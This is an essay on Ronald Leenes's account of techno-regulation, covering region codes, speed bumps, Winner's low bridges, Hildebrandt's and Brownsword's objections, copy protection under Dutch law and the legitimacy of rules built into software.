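# Ronald Leenes on techno-regulation: rules built into technology and their legitimacy

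## What techno-regulation is and how it works

Techno-regulation is the deliberate use of technology to regulate people's behaviour. A DVD player from a Dutch shop, for example, plays discs coded for Europe but not discs coded for North America, although the machine is able to read both. This rule is built into the player's software because the media industry wanted to set prices and release dates by region. Speed bumps, ticket gates and login screens are other examples. Lawyers are interested in such devices because they serve some of the functions of law, yet the people subject to the rule need not know it, and often no official has to enforce it.

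Ronald Leenes is professor of regulation by technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He took the term "techno-regulation" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword and set out his account of it in his inaugural lecture of April 2010, which he subtitled a defence of technology as an instrument of regulation. He published an article in English, "Framing Techno-Regulation", in the journal *Legisprudence* in 2011.

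### Four ways of slowing a car

Leenes's account of techno-regulation starts from a model by Lawrence Lessig, an American constitutional lawyer whose 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* drew lawyers' attention to how software regulates behaviour. Lessig identifies four ways of steering behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, which includes computer code as well as the built environment. In *Harde lessen* ("Hard lessons"), Leenes (2010) explains them using the example of a Dutch residential street where small children play on the road because the gardens are too small and there are too few parks.

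The municipality can use the law to slow drivers down, by putting up a sign with a limit of 15 kilometres per hour and fining those who ignore it. Neighbours and public-information campaigns can make fast driving on the street shameful, so that offenders face comments, stigma and, at the extreme, exclusion. Taxes can reduce traffic by making cars more expensive to buy or use, as London does with its congestion charge, though Leenes notes that emptier streets may tempt the remaining drivers to go faster. The municipality can also install a speed bump, which itself makes drivers slow down. The only sanction, if it counts as one, is discomfort or a damaged car, and it happens at the same moment as the enforcement. Authorities usually combine these means, adding bumps when the sign does not work and a campaign when the bumps do not work either.

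Leenes likes the simplicity of Lessig's model but finds that Lessig hardly defines its four terms. He also finds it unclear how each instrument works and what norm it imposes, especially for architecture and the market. To fill this gap, he turns to Andrew Murray and Colin Scott, who in 2002 described regulation as a control system. Such a system has a way to set a standard, gather information about what is happening, and change behaviour that departs from the standard. With a thermostat, for example, the resident sets the temperature, and the device keeps measuring the room and switches the heating on or off to return it to that temperature.

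The DVD player also fits the scheme. Its standard is the rule that the disc's code must match the player's. It gathers information by reading the disc, and it changes behaviour by not showing the film if the codes differ. For a speed limit, these functions fall to a legislature, a police officer and perhaps a court, at different times and with a chance of failure at each step. In the player, one piece of software performs all three when the disc goes in. The speed bump fits less neatly, since a ridge in the road measures nothing. The table that Leenes adapts from Murray and Scott lists the information step for product design as "interaction with the user". That phrase is broad enough to cover a wheel hitting a bump, but when read that broadly it no longer describes gathering information.

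### From Black's definition to Leenes's own

Many legal definitions confine regulation to rules that the state makes and backs with sanctions. At the other extreme, Robert Baldwin and Martin Cave count every form of social control, intended or not. In 2010 Leenes chose a definition between these two, from the regulation scholar Julia Black, who defines regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The regulator wants that behaviour to meet certain standards or goals and intends to bring about a result that can be named at least in broad terms. Regulation may involve setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour, the same three parts that Murray and Scott identify.

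Leenes's own definition makes technology the means of that attempt. *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace* (Leenes 2019) gives the definition in English as the "deliberate employment of technology to regulate human behaviour", citing both the lecture and the 2011 article. In the lecture, he uses "technology" to mean manufactured things, not the wider systems in which people make and use them. The word "deliberate" preserves Black's "attempt" and "intention", and it excludes effects of a design that nobody intended.

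Black defines regulation by what the regulator is trying to do, without requiring the regulator to be the state. A company that sets out to change how its customers use a film or a website therefore regulates them, as a municipality regulates drivers with a speed bump. Leenes points out that a state-only definition would exclude the region code, however firmly it constrains the viewer.

The 2019 article, the opening editorial of the journal *Technology and Regulation*, connects this broad view to an old dispute among lawyers. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference in Chicago that a separate law of cyberspace made as little sense as a "law of the horse". A course that collected every case about horses, from sales to kicks, would miss the general principles that decide them. Lessig replied that cyberspace does offer a general lesson about the limits of law as a regulator,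 because code regulates there too. Leenes does not think this reply puts the subject on a par with contract or tort, and adds that philosophers of technology had long known that artefacts regulate. He defends the field on the ground that it studies how one might regulate as well as what the law is, and so needs philosophers and economists alongside lawyers. He also concedes that much about techno-regulation remains unsettled. Its forms range from gentle nudges to hard technical limits, and they differ in how much choice they leave people, how aware people are of them and how strongly they compel.

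Leenes has since changed his definition of regulation. In *Regulating the new* (2026), a book that grew out of his course for law students, he adopts the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that Black's definition, read literally, would cover a parent coaxing a child to eat more vegetables, or a firm's marketing department. His new working definition requires that the attempt address "a collective concern or problem". Companies can still be regulators under this definition, and Leenes ranks Google and Meta among the most influential. The region code is harder to classify as regulation than it was in 2010, because dividing the world market for films primarily serves the media industry, and one would have to argue that it also addresses a collective concern. It is unclear how firmly Leenes holds to the narrower definition, since at the end of the same chapter he describes regulation as any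 sustained, focused attempt to change others' behaviour towards some end, which is close to Black's definition. The book also extends Lessig's four ways of regulating to eight. One of them is code, which includes parking bollards as well as online filters.

### Regulative and constitutive techno-norms

A techno-norm is a rule of behaviour built into a device or program. People can disobey some techno-norms but not others. Leenes borrows a pair of terms for this difference from the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt.

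Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, distinguishes regulative from constitutive legal rules. A speed limit is regulative because it governs an activity that exists without it, so a driver who breaks the limit is still driving. The rule that couples must marry at the civil registry is constitutive because it determines what counts as a marriage, so a couple who skip the registry are not married. Hildebrandt applies the same distinction to a house with energy-saving equipment. Displays that show the occupants how much power they use while cooking or showering are regulative, since they may induce a change of habit but leave the choice open. A house that blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day once consumption has passed a threshold is constitutive, because it rules out non-compliance.

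As Hildebrandt observes, written law can take away a person's legal competence to perform an activity such as driving, but the person can still start the car. A device that detects fatigue and acts on the motor takes away the ability to drive as well.

In the lecture, Leenes illustrates the distinction with street furniture. A speed bump is regulative because drivers can still choose to take it too fast, even though it makes clear that they should slow down. A row of *Amsterdammertjes*, the posts that line pavements in Amsterdam, is constitutive because it makes parking on the pavement physically impossible. Three pages later, however, he compares the bump with a road sign that supports the same norm, and calls the bump constitutive and the sign regulative, because the bump works automatically whereas road users have to interpret the sign. In a footnote he concedes that, strictly speaking,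 the bump also needs interpretation, or at least attention.

By Hildebrandt's test the first label is right, since people can and do drive over speed bumps too fast. The second label seems to concern a different question, whether a device acts on the car or on the driver's understanding. The two are easy to confuse because Leenes distinguishes the bump from the bollard by the degree to which each enforces the norm. A bump looks permissive next to a steel post but coercive next to a painted sign. The answer also depends on the norm. A driver can easily break a limit of 15 kilometres per hour on a street with bumps, but can hardly cross a bump comfortably at 80. Leenes raises this difficulty in another footnote, where he asks what the norm inside the technology is. The two terms work better as the ends of a scale than as separate categories, and placing a device on that scale requires first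 stating the norm and the user. The user matters because a region code that stops an ordinary viewer will not stop somebody who has downloaded a tool to remove it.

### What software adds

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann wanted to take software out of Lessig's category of architecture and treat it as a separate way of regulating because software, unlike concrete, can change after it is built. Leenes grants the point but keeps Lessig's four categories in the lecture. He also adopts Grimmelmann's three properties of software. Software is automated, so once a programmer has set it going, it applies its rules without anyone stepping in. It is immediate, because it prevents the unwanted act and makes later punishment unnecessary. It is also plastic, because programmers can build in any restriction they can think of and express in code, and can usually change it later.

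Leenes derives from these properties several ways in which software differs from statutes and physical architecture. Enforcement is nearly total because the response is immediate, which leaves no time for an offender to escape or an official to ignore the breach. The rule can also be completely opaque. A speed bump usually has a sign giving the speed at which a car can cross it undamaged, but a program need not give notice, so a user who cannot do something may never learn that a rule is the cause.

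Software is also more fragile than other forms of regulation. Pulling a bollard out of the pavement frees only one parking space, but somebody who cracks a copy protection can put the method online for others to use anywhere. Leenes calls the enforcement of the region code almost perfect, but notes in the same place that all sorts of tools for breaking the code are available.

Software also differs from legislation in the kind of rule it can hold. Legislation often relies on open norms, which are rules with an evaluative term that leaves room for judgement, such as "reasonableness and fairness" in the Dutch Civil Code. Such a term lets the legislature attach legal consequences to values it does not spell out. It also gives the people who apply the rule some freedom, but reduces legal certainty. The speed limit on the residential street began as a vaguer rule too. Dutch traffic rules prescribe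 walking pace there and do not say how fast that is. In 1999 the Dutch Supreme Court put it at 15 kilometres per hour, after police tests had shown that a car cannot generally be driven as slowly as a person walks.

Leenes doubts that code can leave room for judgement. A constitutive techno-norm either allows an action or prevents it, and partly allowing it seems impossible. He reads Grimmelmann as agreeing that software suits cases where fixed rules are appropriate and is unattractive where the decision calls for discretion. Leenes remarks that programmers could make an iPod drop its copying restrictions after the user has pressed "play" five times, "menu" six times and "volume up" three times, but applying even such a specific rule would involve no judgement. He does not present the doubt as proof, and it is a weaker objection to regulative techno-norms, which leave the judgement to the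 user. For example, a driver with a badly injured passenger can decide to take a speed bump fast.

Hildebrandt reaches a similar worry by considering printed text. Text can suggest a particular interpretation but cannot enforce one, and she regards that openness as central to constitutional democracy. She therefore asks whether technology could embody legal protections while preserving that openness.

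Code has limited room for open norms, but Leenes suggests that the plasticity of software may compensate for this. An update can introduce or lift a restriction, so a regulator can react to what happens when people use the device, much as society reacts to court rulings on open norms. Both methods allow a rule to adapt over the years, but Leenes's caution is justified because they differ in individual cases. A judge can weigh circumstances that nobody foresaw before deciding about the person in court, whereas an update arrives after the device has already blocked the user.

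Whoever controls the software also decides whether it is corrected, and control after the sale can work against the user. Amazon had sold electronic editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* for its Kindle reader without the necessary rights. In 2009, at the rightholder's demand, it removed the books from its shop and remotely deleted the copies customers had already bought. Amazon apologised publicly and said it would not delete works from customers' devices again.

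## Deliberate and incidental effects of design

Every designed object makes some actions possible and rules out others, so defining techno-regulation requires deciding which of these effects count as regulation. In his lecture, Leenes compares three discs that a DVD player may fail to play: a film with the wrong region code, a music CD and a vinyl record. He considers only the rejection of the film to be techno-regulation.

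### Three discs and one player

The media industry has divided the world into nine DVD regions. Region 1 covers the United States and Canada, while region 2 includes most of Europe, Japan, the Middle East, Greenland and South Africa. The licence that manufacturers need from the DVD Forum, an industry body, requires their players to observe the region code. A rejected disc is still a DVD, and the player would play it if one bit were different. Leenes therefore regards the region code as a restriction deliberately imposed within the player's own domain.

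A vinyl record does not fit into a DVD player's tray. Designers who build a machine for small discs exclude every other object, and buyers can tell from the name "DVD player" what the machine is for. The CD is harder to classify because most users cannot tell it from a DVD by sight. To play one, the machine needs software that interprets the music data, and the manufacturer deliberately decides whether to include it. Leenes is "inclined" not to call the missing software techno-regulation, since a CD is not a DVD by the technical definition. Eight pages later he asks again whether it is techno-regulation or just a design choice, and leaves the question open.

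A deliberate design choice is not always an attempt to regulate. A manufacturer who leaves the software for playing music CDs out of a DVD player chooses as deliberately as one who installs a region check, so the difference must lie in the purpose. Leaving the software out to make customers buy a separate CD player would be an attempt to change their behaviour, but leaving it out to save money would not, even though the two machines would be identical.

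Leenes's other reasons are weaker. A manufacturer chooses the product's name, and could sell a "region 2 player" whose domain did not include American discs. That the machine could otherwise play the film is more informative, because people who block a working function usually have a reason, but it is only evidence of their purpose. Leenes expects no general test. He describes a range from pure functionality to deliberately built-in norms, and says each case must be judged in the setting where people make and use the device.

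### Why Leenes requires intention

Leenes includes intention in his definition of techno-regulation because intended effects and side effects would otherwise be indistinguishable. An intended effect is part of the norm because the designer wants people to behave that way, whereas a side effect may change behaviour just as much without the designer having asked for it.

Legislation has side effects too. Leenes's example is the Dutch social assistance law of the late 1980s, which was meant to get claimants back into work, so taking a part-time job was not supposed to reduce anyone's total income. The law's many interlocking supplements and deductions each made sense alone, but in certain cases they combined to leave claimants who took a job worse off, which hardly anyone could have foreseen. Those claimants had a financial reason to refuse work, but it would be odd to conclude that the legislature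 had set a norm against part-time jobs.

Leenes expects technology to have side effects. Many DVDs do not let viewers skip the advertisements, which might drive some viewers to copy the film or download it without paying. Leenes calls this a second-order effect rather than techno-regulation in the narrow sense. He counts side effects as second-order whether they were foreseen or only emerge in use. The label suits the DVD example, where the effect works against the company that caused it. It is less convincing when a designer foresees a side effect, benefits from it and leaves the design unchanged.

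### The low bridges of Long Island

The best-known example of a norm built into concrete comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Some two hundred bridges over the parkways of Long Island, outside New York City, are unusually low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built that way to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. White car owners could drive to the public park at Jones Beach, but poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, could not get there by bus along these roads. Winner took the story, including the racist motive, from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

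The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found little support for this account. As far as he could tell, the evidence for Moses's motive was two conversations Caro had decades later, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner. Other roads led to the beaches. Above all, American parkways were closed to buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, with a single exception near Washington, so Moses "could hardly have let buses on his parkways". Engineers told Joerges that this ban left no reason to pay for higher bridges.

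Leenes uses the dispute to show how hard it can be to tell whether the norm or the techno-norm came first. In Winner's account, the bridges embody a rule that Moses made up, while in Joerges's they implement a traffic ban that already existed. Measuring the bridges cannot settle which account is right, and both could be true, since a planner with Moses's alleged views could have welcomed the ban and built bridges that would outlast it. Joerges weakens the evidence for the racist motive without disproving it, and he concedes that the story "could well have been so".

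Leenes remarks in a footnote that the bridges regulate behaviour whatever their builders' motives were. This is hard to reconcile with his definition. Suppose buses were already banned and the engineers built the bridges low only to save money. The bridges would still stop a bus, but the definition would exclude them because nobody used them to regulate anything.

Leenes also cites Winner to support the requirement of intention, but Winner explicitly rejects it in the paragraph after the one Leenes quotes. Some of Winner's examples are deliberate designs. In the 1880s, for instance, a Chicago manufacturer installed expensive moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost, used them to break the skilled workers' union, and abandoned them after three years. But Winner adds that many of the most important cases "transcend the simple categories" of intended and unintended. One is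 the mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner attributes the concentration to agricultural research that had favoured large producers for decades.

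Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers read Winner's essay too narrowly, as being about single objects and their direct effects. Drawing on the political thinker Hannah Arendt, they treat the bridges as part of the shared material world that makes political relations between people possible. If they are right, the dispute over what Moses wanted leaves out much of what makes the bridges political.

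### Rules without a known source

Leenes tentatively classes the bridges as intrinsic techno-regulation. He introduces the term for cases where the source of the built-in norm is unclear, then uses it more widely for techno-regulation with no clear link to a legislator. The wider use is compatible with his definition. The media industry certainly intended the region code, for example, even though no legislator was behind it.

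A rule can also fit the definition when its source is unknown, provided that somebody meant to set it. Leenes mentions a customer of Apple's iTunes shop who moved from the United States to Canada and found that the music he had bought no longer worked, because the licence was valid only in the United States. The rule restricted him even though he had to discover it by trial and error. Leenes therefore speaks of the "intended normativity" of such devices, and adds that whether the intention succeeds depends on how people use them.

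Leenes's definition of techno-regulation excludes incidental normativity, meaning effects that nobody intended as rules. His category of intrinsic techno-regulation therefore fits the definition only where there was an intention, even if nobody can now say whose it was. Yet Leenes suggests that this category corresponds to Winner's "inherently political technologies" and to Hildebrandt's non-legal norms, and neither concept depends on a designer's intention. Winner's term covers systems that seem to require, or closely fit, a particular arrangement of power, and he discusses the bridges under a different heading. Hildebrandt's concept includes constraints that nobody deliberately issued.

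### A wider map of effects

Three years after the lecture, Leenes himself criticised the narrow focus of the debate in *Abort, Retry, Fail*, a chapter written with Bibi van den Berg of Leiden University (Van den Berg and Leenes, 2013). They argue that writers on techno-regulation concentrate on legal rules enforced by devices and so neglect gentler ways of influencing people, and that the focus on intention hides the many effects that designers never planned. They propose the broader term "techno-effects" for every kind of impact that technology has on behaviour, and sort these effects by whether the designer intends them, how much choice the user has and how aware the user is of being influenced.

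| Type of effect | Example | Does the designer intend it? | Can the user resist it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A simulator that shows teenagers what drunk driving is like | Yes | Yes, freely |
| Nudging | A default setting in a pension plan or program | Yes | Yes, but few people do |
| Affordances | A shape that shows at a glance how to use a product | Yes | Hardly |
| Techno-regulation | A ticket gate | Yes | No |
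| Scripts | A women's shaver that cannot be unscrewed | Usually not | To a limited extent |
| Human-like responses | Confiding in a computer program | Usually not | Hardly or not at all |

Persuasive technology tries to convince people fairly openly. The driving simulator reacts late and exaggerates the steering, and the teenagers who use it can still ignore the lesson. Nudging, a term from the American scholars Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means arranging a choice so that people tend to pick the option considered best for them. Anyone can change a default setting, but most people leave it alone, and many do not notice they had a choice.

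Affordances are the actions that an object offers its user. The design researcher Donald Norman urged designers to make them so clear that a product needs no instructions. Van den Berg and Leenes argue that people respond to such cues too automatically to have a real choice, and therefore place affordances close to techno-regulation. This seems too strong, since someone who pulls a door because of the shape of its handle can still push it, whereas a traveller without a ticket cannot open the gate.

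Scripts are assumptions about users that designers build into a product, often without realising it, partly because they tend to treat themselves as the typical user. The Dutch researcher Ellen van Oost compared Philips shavers for men and women. The men's models were grey and black, with dials and with screws that let the owner open them. The women's models came in pastel colours without visible screws, and the company sold them as cosmetic devices. In van Oost's view, the design encouraged men to see themselves as good with technology and discouraged women from doing so. Women could still buy a men's shaver or find a way to open their own, but they would have to notice a script before they could deliberately challenge it.

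The last type covers people's tendency to treat machines as human. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. In later experiments, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people were polite to computers and enjoyed their flattery, but denied it when asked. Weizenbaum had not wanted such reactions and was disturbed by them, but van den Berg and Leenes point out that designers and regulators could provoke them on purpose. Whether an effect is intended therefore depends on the particular design.

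The complaint about legal rules applies to other writers more than to Leenes's lecture, which included private rules and techno-norms that people can disobey. The 2013 chapter uses "techno-regulation" more narrowly, for rules that people cannot disobey. It is also inconsistent about whether the norm must be legal. Its title comes from an old error message that gave computer users three options, none of which saved their work. Van den Berg and Leenes say the message was not strictly techno-regulation because it upheld no legal norm, but they count the region code as techno-regulation even though they call it a non-legal standard.

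Van den Berg and Leenes warn that regulators who look only at deliberate regulation may miss effective ways of steering people, or overlook unplanned effects of their own measures, which can undermine the legitimacy of those measures. Citizens may be subject to norms that they cannot see and therefore cannot easily criticise or challenge in court. A driver caught by a speed camera usually knows which rule applied and can contest the fine, but many travellers do not realise that a ticket gate enforces a term of their contract with the transport company. The risk is even greater when the regulator does not know about the norm either. Van den Berg and Leenes recommend leaving people room to choose, although they also describe the unused means of influence as an opportunity for regulators.

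The broader term did not replace the older one in Leenes's work, and his 2019 definition kept the word "deliberate".

### Hildebrandt's objections

Hildebrandt had already argued in 2008 for a concept of normativity that does not depend on what the designer of a law or technology intended. For her, a device's normativity is the way it "actually constrains human actions", whether by inviting, enforcing, discouraging or preventing them. She uses the term without judging whether the effect is good or bad. She notes that people commonly call unplanned effects "side effects" even when they outweigh the planned ones.

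Hildebrandt and Leenes debated the subject in 2011 in the Dutch journal *Recht der Werkelijkheid*. In *Technoregulering*, Leenes (2011) started from Black's definition of regulation and warned that techno-regulation hides its norms and easily turns into administration or discipline rather than law. Hildebrandt, in *Technologische en juridische normativiteit*, largely agreed that it threatens to merge making rules, the legislator's task, with carrying them out. But she rejected the perspective behind the definition. She argued that treating regulation as changing behaviour means viewing people from the outside, as objects to be steered, whereas the law should treat them as legal subjects. In her 2008 article she had described legal norms as obligations that citizens also feel towards one another, which a theory concerned only with whether behaviour changes largely leaves out.

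Hildebrandt's reply also called for attention to how technological infrastructures affect existing rights such as privacy, even when no regulator intended the effect. The two objections support each other, because a theory that begins with the regulator's goals tends to treat everything else as secondary. However, in another 2011 article, she defended building legal protection into computer systems and denied that this amounts to techno-regulation.

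The difference matters most for harm that nobody intended. In the 1970s, disabled people in the United States protested against buses, buildings and pavements that they could not use. Winner attributes these designs to long neglect rather than to any wish to exclude. By the lecture's definition they were not techno-regulation, so its questions about who set the norm and whether it binds would not arise, although other areas of law might still offer a remedy. The 2013 chapter would include them as techno-effects and urge regulators to look for such effects in their own measures. On Hildebrandt's view, the designs had a normative effect from the start, and the important question is how they affected people's rights. The outcome of the protests favours her approach, because people redesigned many of these things once the problem became public, and nobody first had to prove that the original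 designers meant harm.

But her concept is very broad. The tray that will not hold a vinyl record constrains its user, and so does every wall, so a further standard is needed to pick out the effects that matter. Existing rights provide one for some kinds of harm but not all. The farm workers who lost their jobs to the tomato harvester had no evident right to keep them, and the lawsuit brought on their behalf instead challenged the university's use of tax money. Leenes's definition is narrower, but it identifies somebody who can be asked to justify the rule. It is least satisfactory when the owner of a building learns that its steps keep wheelchair users out and does nothing. Because exclusion was never the purpose, it would still count as a second-order effect under the lecture's definition, even though the owner has now knowingly decided to keep the steps.

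## Who sets the rule, whether it binds and what makes it legitimate

The rule inside a device may come from a government, a company or a single person. A municipality that installs speed bumps has first made a political decision about traffic. Leenes regards the DVD region code as a form of self-regulation by an industry. The director David Lynch dislikes viewers jumping around in his films, so the DVD of *Mulholland Drive* doesn't let them go back to an earlier scene. Leenes leaves individual rule-makers such as Lynch aside and concentrates on governments and companies. Governments normally have the power to make binding rules, so the main problem with their rules is legitimacy. With companies, it is also unclear whether customers have any legal duty to obey.

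### The web filter and the police blacklist

Leenes uses a web filter to show how techno-regulation by the state can go wrong, though speed bumps make it look harmless. Suppose the legislature orders internet providers to block sites with images of child sexual abuse, whose owners may live beyond the reach of its courts. A user who tries to visit such a site might see an ordinary error message that the browser cannot find the server. The provider could instead display a notice that it has blocked the site for illegal content. The filter works equally well either way, but the error message leaves users unaware that a rule exists or that anyone is steering them. Leenes adds in a footnote that even the notice is vague and should name the relevant article of the Criminal Code.

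A legislature has a practical reason to publicise its written laws, since people cannot follow a rule they have never heard of. A constitutive techno-norm works even if people don't know about it, so legitimacy is the only remaining reason to make it known. Leenes finds legitimacy hard to define, but takes it to combine procedural conditions on the use of power, such as openness, accountability and democratic decision-making, with some fit between the values of those in power and the community's values. A hidden rule fails the procedural conditions because citizens cannot debate it and the legislature can avoid answering for it. The duty to publish statutes does not automatically extend to the rules governments put into software.

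The Dutch national police ran a filter of this kind. They made an agreement with the large internet providers and gave them a blacklist of foreign domain names that the police judged to offer abuse images. The providers had to block these names and send visitors to a "stop page", so the rule was not hidden. But Stol and colleagues, whose 2008 study Leenes cites, found that the police had no power to make the agreement, so it was legally invalid. The researchers thought it wrong for a state under the rule of law to use a defective instrument, even for a legitimate aim. In September 2009 the justice minister announced that providers and other companies would set up their own body to design filters and maintain the list. Leenes objects that the government was passing the question of legitimacy to the market.

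Leenes notes that publishing the blacklist would help people find the images, so the authorities can disclose that a filter exists and which law it enforces, but not the full list. Someone independent would have to check the list for the public, and Leenes does not suggest who.

### Brownsword's two objections

Brownsword raised two objections to techno-regulation in a 2005 article, and Leenes considers both central. The first is that people do not always know which behaviour the regulator wants, or that anyone is pushing them towards it. The second is that doing the right thing means very little when doing the wrong thing is impossible. In what Brownsword calls a moral community, people follow norms mainly because they endorse them, and he fears that constitutive techno-norms leave no room for this.

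His example is a fully automatic car. People accept it at first because it makes the roads safer. Years later nobody remembers the debate about introducing it, and the car has become "just how you are transported from East to West". Brownsword concludes that "a fully techno-regulated community is no longer an operative moral community".

Leenes says he does not know whether he shares this pessimism, but he adds the concern to his research agenda. His hesitation is reasonable, because a ticket gate removes only one of a traveller's many opportunities to be honest, and no single device produces the *fully* regulated community in Brownsword's conclusion. It also matters who would suffer from the wrong choice. Few people would leave abuse images accessible so that others could show their virtue by not looking. Still, greater openness would only answer the complaint about ignorance. Even if users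 were told which law a filter enforces, it would remove the choice just as completely. And if people forget why each device was introduced, as Brownsword expects, they may not notice how many choices they have lost.

Ződi and Bódig, in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, reply to Brownsword and others that a more likely outcome is a difficult balance between several ways of guiding behaviour, including law. Brownsword, in *Technology As Regulation*, expects discontent with imperfect human governance to build support for technological tools, but he also expects people to resist tools that they distrust or that violate dignity or privacy.

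### The copy-protected CD

Leenes examines private rules through the example of a CD he owns, the soundtrack of the film *2046*. He wants to play a copy in his car to keep the original from being stolen or scratched. He imagines that the manufacturer has added copy protection that makes this impossible and has printed a ban on copying on the packaging. He asks whether he would break a legal obligation by cracking the protection. He offers three possible readings and says all of them need further study.

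On one reading, the copy protection enforces a contract. The buyer accepts the printed licence by opening the package, so cracking the protection breaches the contract. Leenes leaves aside the dispute over whether opening a package can bind anyone.

Alternatively, the copy protection might itself be the terms of the contract. Dutch law generally lets people enter into legal transactions in any form, and Leenes asks why technology could not be such a form. The printed licence would then be unnecessary. But it is unclear how buyers could know terms that nobody has written down, or how they would have agreed to them. Some people who use a device may also have no contract with its maker. Leenes and his Tilburg colleague Corien Prins had already argued in 2006 that having similar aims does not make built-in norms and contract terms legally the same.

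The obligation might also come from article 29a of the Dutch Copyright Act, under which anyone who circumvents an effective technical protection, and knows or should know it, acts unlawfully. For the CD, this is the firmest basis for the obligation, since it applies whether or not the buyer has a contract with the rightholder. It does not cover devices unrelated to copyright. Where neither a contract nor a statute supports a techno-norm, Leenes thinks the user may have no legal duty to tolerate it.

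Leenes returned to this possibility in "Framing Techno-Regulation". He writes, in a passage that the legal scholar Diver (2022) quotes in *Digisprudence*, that a norm may be legally void and still regulate behaviour for as long as it remains in the device, so that "legitimacy and effectiveness may be disjoint in practice". He is contrasting effectiveness with legal validity, which is narrower than legitimacy as the lecture defines it. A rule can be valid in law and still have a poor claim to legitimacy, as with the copy protection on the CD.

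Article 16b of the Copyright Act allows people to make a few copies of certain works for their own use. Leenes stresses that this is a privilege and not a positive right. The copy protection makes the privilege worthless in practice, and article 29a prohibits the buyer from cracking the protection to make those copies. A manufacturer can thus undo, without consulting anybody, the compromise that the legislature reached after weighing the interests of rightholders against those of consumers and considering the harm that small-scale copying does.

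The legislature saw the problem and included a partial solution in the fourth paragraph of article 29a, which lets the government require rightholders to give lawful users the means to make such copies. However, the paragraph excludes works that people obtain under contract at a time and place of their own choosing. This exclusion seems to cover works bought from most online shops, which were already replacing the CD.

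### Why customers cannot simply go elsewhere

One could reply that companies do not need the same kind of legitimacy as governments. Leenes quotes a passage in which Lessig says that people require public debate for public regulation but not for private action, although Lessig adds that whether code should meet public standards is open to argument. Private parties may arrange their affairs as they like within the law. Unlike citizens, who cannot get away from the government, customers who dislike one company's terms can choose another company.

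Leenes doubts that this choice means much online. A few international companies dominated the market for media and online services and made it hard for customers to leave. When he gave his lecture, Apple's iTunes store had just made its ten-billionth sale and Facebook had more than 400 million users. Facebook's users and the Canadian privacy authority had opposed some of its features, but in his view the company remained very powerful.

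Customers also cannot avoid a restriction they do not know about. Philips patented a technique that stops viewers from skipping the advertisements in recorded television programmes. In its application, Philips acknowledged that customers might think their recorder was broken, and proposed to inform them well about the restriction. Dutch consumer law gives buyers some protection when a product lacks the properties they could normally expect. But Leenes observes that people throw away printed terms unread and agree to online ones almost automatically, so disclosure may achieve little.

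The lecture also gives examples of customers sometimes winning. Music buyers objected in large numbers to digital rights management, the software that limits how people copy and play what they have bought. Apple said several times that it wanted to abandon these restrictions, and by 2010 it was selling much of its music without them. Sony had earlier dropped a copy-protection system after protests that its CDs installed hidden software on customers' computers. Because people in both cases knew what they were objecting to, the examples weaken Leenes's doubts about customers' market power more than his worry about hidden rules.

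### A duty of care

Leenes looks for a remedy in a 2004 Dutch government policy paper, *Bruikbare Rechtsorde* ("A usable legal order"), which sought to give citizens and companies more responsibility. It proposed, among other things, a statutory duty of care, under which the legislature names an interest that companies must protect but does not prescribe in detail how. For copy protection, such a duty would require developers to respect all the interests that copyright law balances, including the buyer's as well as the rightholder's.

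A company that writes techno-norms decides what its users can do, and not only how it acts itself, as it would under an ordinary duty of care. Leenes therefore wants both the company and its users to know which interest the law protects. He proposes that developers and representatives of users hold talks to work out which interests are at stake and what behaviour they want. The government would state the protected interests clearly and could help organise the talks. In 2006, Leenes and Prins had argued that the government should create a level playing field where both sides have a choice, and that this requires a transparent and understandable process.

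The proposal usefully puts the open norm outside the code, where somebody can apply it. A developer can consider what is reasonable before writing the software, and a court could review the result. But Leenes says little about enforcement, and does not explain what would happen if the talks failed or why a company as powerful as Facebook would treat its users as equals in them. A duty in Dutch law would also have limited influence over a product designed for the whole world.

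The 2011 article sets a similar ideal. In Diver's account, Leenes asks for openness about techno-norms and how they come about. Ideally, the people subject to a private rule would regard it as legitimate because its makers had engaged them in deliberation, which "requires a free flow of unhindered vital information". This helps to explain the warning in his Dutch article of the same year, where Leenes contrasts law with mere administration or discipline. Law in this sense addresses people who can understand a rule and argue about it. The lecture opens with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 1787 prison design, in which inmates discipline themselves because a guard may be watching. Those inmates know that they are under supervision, unlike a user who sees a false error message.

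### Legitimacy before or after release

Legal theorists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from how a rule was made, from output legitimacy, which comes from its results. Goldoni, in *The normativity of code as law*, argues that inquiry into the legitimacy of code should focus on how it is made. Diver quotes three of his reasons: code is often difficult to reverse once it is in use, its opacity makes its effects hard to trace, and people tend to take default settings for natural facts. Goldoni proposes two principles: the rules must be knowable, so that people can hold the rule-makers to account, and those subject to the rules must have a say in making them.

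Diver agrees that checks after release come too late, and holds that nobody should release illegitimate code. But he expects little public participation in the design work of private companies, so he concentrates on the design decisions themselves and sets standards for the finished software. It should leave users a choice and show where its rules come from, what they are for and how they operate. It should also allow for delay and oversight, so that people can contest what it does.

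The earlier cases partly support this approach. Someone who agreed with the aim of the police blacklist could still see that the police had made it without authority. Sony withdrew its copy protection, but only after the hidden software had reached its customers' computers. The claim that code is hard to reverse is less convincing for software that a company can update remotely.

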